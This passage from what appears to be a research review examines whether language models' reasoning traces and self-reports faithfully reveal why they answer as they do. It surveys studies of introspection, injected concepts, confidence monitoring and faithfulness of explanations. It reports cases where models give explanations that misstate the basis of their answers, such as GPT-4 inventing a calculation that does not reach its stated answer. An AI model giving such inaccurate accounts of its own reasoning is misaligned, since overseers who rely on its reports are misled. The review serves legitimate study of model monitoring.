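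One question asked for Tsutomu Seki's occupation, and the document wrongly described him as a politician. Under both prompts, Claude recalled that Seki was a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. Under one prompt, it added that a different Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, and accepted the document's claim. Under the other, it noted that the claim didn't fit what it knew, and rejected the claim.

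Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of such an argument is a display of knowledge that stays the same whatever the model decides. This fairly describes the Seki case, but it doesn't follow that the arguments misreport the decision. The prompt changed while the model's knowledge of Seki stayed the same, so a faithful explanation would include how much weight the model gave to the document and how much to its own memory. That information would most likely appear in the phrases that Jeripity Venkata removed. Embeddings can also miss a small change that reverses the meaning, both here and in the resampling experiments.

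The 96% figure also comes from explanations in the models' replies. For the three models whose separate traces were available, the traces behind opposite answers differed more than the replies did (similarity of 0.709 against 0.787). Nearly all of that gap came from Gemini. GPT-4o was the only model whose replies differed reliably more when its answer changed than when it stayed the same. No model contributed more than 13 of the 71 pairs.

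The models' confidence ratings contained some information. On obscure questions, models that gave lower ratings were more likely to follow the document, while the subject's popularity no longer predicted their choice. Ratings were also slightly higher when the model had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation was only 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Jeripity Venkata recommends monitoring confidence instead of arguments, but this signal is very weak. Claude's ratings were related to its decisions in opposite ways under different prompts. Each model also gave its rating after writing its argument, so it could have based the rating on that argument.

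### What counts as introspection

A model that could observe its own computation could report more than its text reveals. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) defines introspection as self-report that is accurate and grounded. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. For example, a model's report that it compared the lengths of two rivers counts as introspection if it did compare them and would have said something else had it simply recalled which river is longer. If a model says it is a language model because its developers trained it to say so, the statement is accurate but not grounded.

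Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, adds two conditions. The model can't simply infer its state from text it has already written, and it must represent the state as its own before reporting it. The first condition excludes a model that rereads its trace and summarises it, although that summary can still describe the computation correctly if the trace did. The second is hard to test, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it.

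### Do models know things about themselves that others can't?

One test is whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to answer questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" without writing out their reasoning. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same information. Llama 3 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was generally more capable.

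The researchers also changed a model's behaviour with further training, without telling it what had changed, and its predictions about itself shifted to match the new behaviour. But the models failed on more complex tasks, such as predicting properties of a story they would write. Even on the simple tasks, training raised GPT-4o's accuracy only from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, point out that two models may differ in many ways. Llama's outputs might be easier for Llama to predict because it shares all of Llama's habits, not because it can observe itself. Their experiment therefore takes similarity into account. For a pair of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that differ in grammar, a model's direct preference is

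$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better. If models can introspect, a model's reply should match its own probabilities better than it matches those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training. Among 21 open models, Song and colleagues found no such advantage.

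This control is stricter than the one in *Looking Inward*, but it tests a different ability. Song and colleagues used models without special training, which *Looking Inward* had also found to predict themselves poorly. A question about grammar also isn't clearly a question about the model. When asked whether one sentence of a pair is good English, a model should answer from what it knows about English, even if it gives the other sentence a higher probability.

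Two studies from 2026 find some privileged access. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own activations or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same ones. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations were about 5% better for factual questions but no better for mathematics.

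That pattern makes sense if the private information concerns memory. An observer can judge whether an algebra problem is hard by looking at it, but whether a model has stored the Danube's length depends on the model. However, the researchers used external probes to find this information in the model, so the study doesn't show that the model can report it.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) did ask models for reports, such as predicting a later word of their own response or which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it. Without special training, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But the main comparison doesn't match models for similarity, so it doesn't answer Song and colleagues' objection.

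None of these studies required a model to give the reason for its answer. I may know that I will order coffee tomorrow without knowing whether habit or taste explains it, and a model could predict that it will say the Danube is longer without being able to report whether it will rely on the rivers' lengths.

### From planted thoughts to reasons

Lindsey's main experiment tests whether models can detect states that researchers have planted. Lindsey planted the idea of capital letters by steering, as Cox and colleagues did, using the difference between a model's activations on text in capitals and on ordinary text. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything that could have revealed the idea. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected idea in this way about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

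This is good evidence that some self-reports depend on the state they describe, because the researcher knew what the state was. But the models usually failed, and Lindsey warns that they may have made up further details, such as how the thought felt. Noticing a foreign idea is also much simpler than identifying which of many ordinary facts led to an answer.

Another of these experiments comes closer to testing whether a model can report its reasons. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and Claude later called it an accident. When Lindsey also added the concept of bread to Claude's activations before that word, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude was evidently using its earlier internal state to judge where the word had come from. But Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept, so Claude's conclusion was wrong. A report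 can therefore be grounded in a model's internal state and still misidentify a cause.

The experiment by Atkinson and colleagues comes closest of these to testing whether a model can report its reasons. They trained Qwen3 models to choose products for 100 fictional characters, such as a washing machine for Gregor Samsa. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, such as noise and price, and the best product had the highest weighted total. The training showed the models only which product to choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices.

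Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model chose well but was poor at describing the weights it used to choose. The correlation between reported and actual weights was about 0.25. It later reached 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report its weights. They then measured which parts of the added training the model used when choosing and when reporting. In 32 matched pairs of models, the overlap averaged 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns. Accurate reports therefore seem to draw on some of the same internal processes as the choices.

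The weights for noise and price explain why Samsa's machine should be the quiet one, but they are stable preferences that apply to every choice, and a reader of a trace wants to know what led to one particular answer. The model may also have learned the weights as facts about Samsa and used them in both tasks, without representing anything about its own decisions. The result also depends on model size. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models chose well, but their reported weights tended to run opposite to their actual ones.

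### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't come from introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) tested whether models' explanations help an observer predict the models' behavior. A second model saw a question with the first model's answer and explanation, then predicted the first model's answer to a related question. Across 18 models, the explanations achieved 11–37% of the greatest possible improvement in these predictions. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about their own criteria. However, 5–15% of the explanations were seriously misleading.

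This is the idea Hase and Potts used for training, and it comes closer to testing a model's reasons than predicting the second character of a response does. If a model says that it recommended a treatment because of the patient's age, the observer can predict how the recommendation would change with a different age. But accurate predictions can't distinguish two methods that give the same answers. An observer who relied on Claude's account of carrying the one would correctly predict every sum that Claude gets right, even though Claude doesn't add that way.

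### People also misreport their reasons

People often do no better when asked why they made a judgement. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions with plausible theories about what usually causes a judgement. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same reasons as the participants. The participants had no apparent advantage over outsiders in this early version of the comparison in *Looking Inward*.

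K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud as they work. On this view, Nisbett and Wilson's examples show mainly that people can't report influences they never noticed. Like thinking aloud, a model's trace is produced during the work. But a person thinking aloud is at least drawing on thoughts they are having, whereas a trace may be part of the process that produces the answer or may only accompany it.

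The philosopher Hilary Kornblith is more pessimistic. As Nagel (2024) recounts in *Reflection, confabulation, and reasoning*, Kornblith holds that when we reflect on why we believe something, we often come up with "a variety of reasons we never had", and so become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Nagel accepts this for beliefs that began as mistakes or guesses, but describes two kinds of cases where reflection works. A person who has just reasoned step by step can remember the steps. Someone who now answers at a glance may have learned the method in stages, which they can legitimately set out again. The second kind doesn't obviously include Claude's addition, because Claude estimates the sum and finds its last digit separately, which isn't a faster version of carrying.

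To illustrate the first kind of case, Nagel gave GPT-4 a problem about ordering pizzas for a basketball tournament. GPT-4 worked through the problem and correctly answered 39. When Nagel asked it to explain its answer, the explanation matched those steps. In another conversation, Nagel made GPT-4 answer in one short sentence, and it answered 61. When explaining that answer, GPT-4 first arrived at 41, then pointed out a mistake and ended at 64.

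GPT-4's successful explanation wouldn't count as introspection by Lindsey's definition, because the model could read the steps in the conversation. But if it had needed those steps to reach 39, the explanation correctly identified part of the basis of the answer. GPT-4 had no steps to read when explaining 61, and it produced a new calculation that didn't lead to 61.
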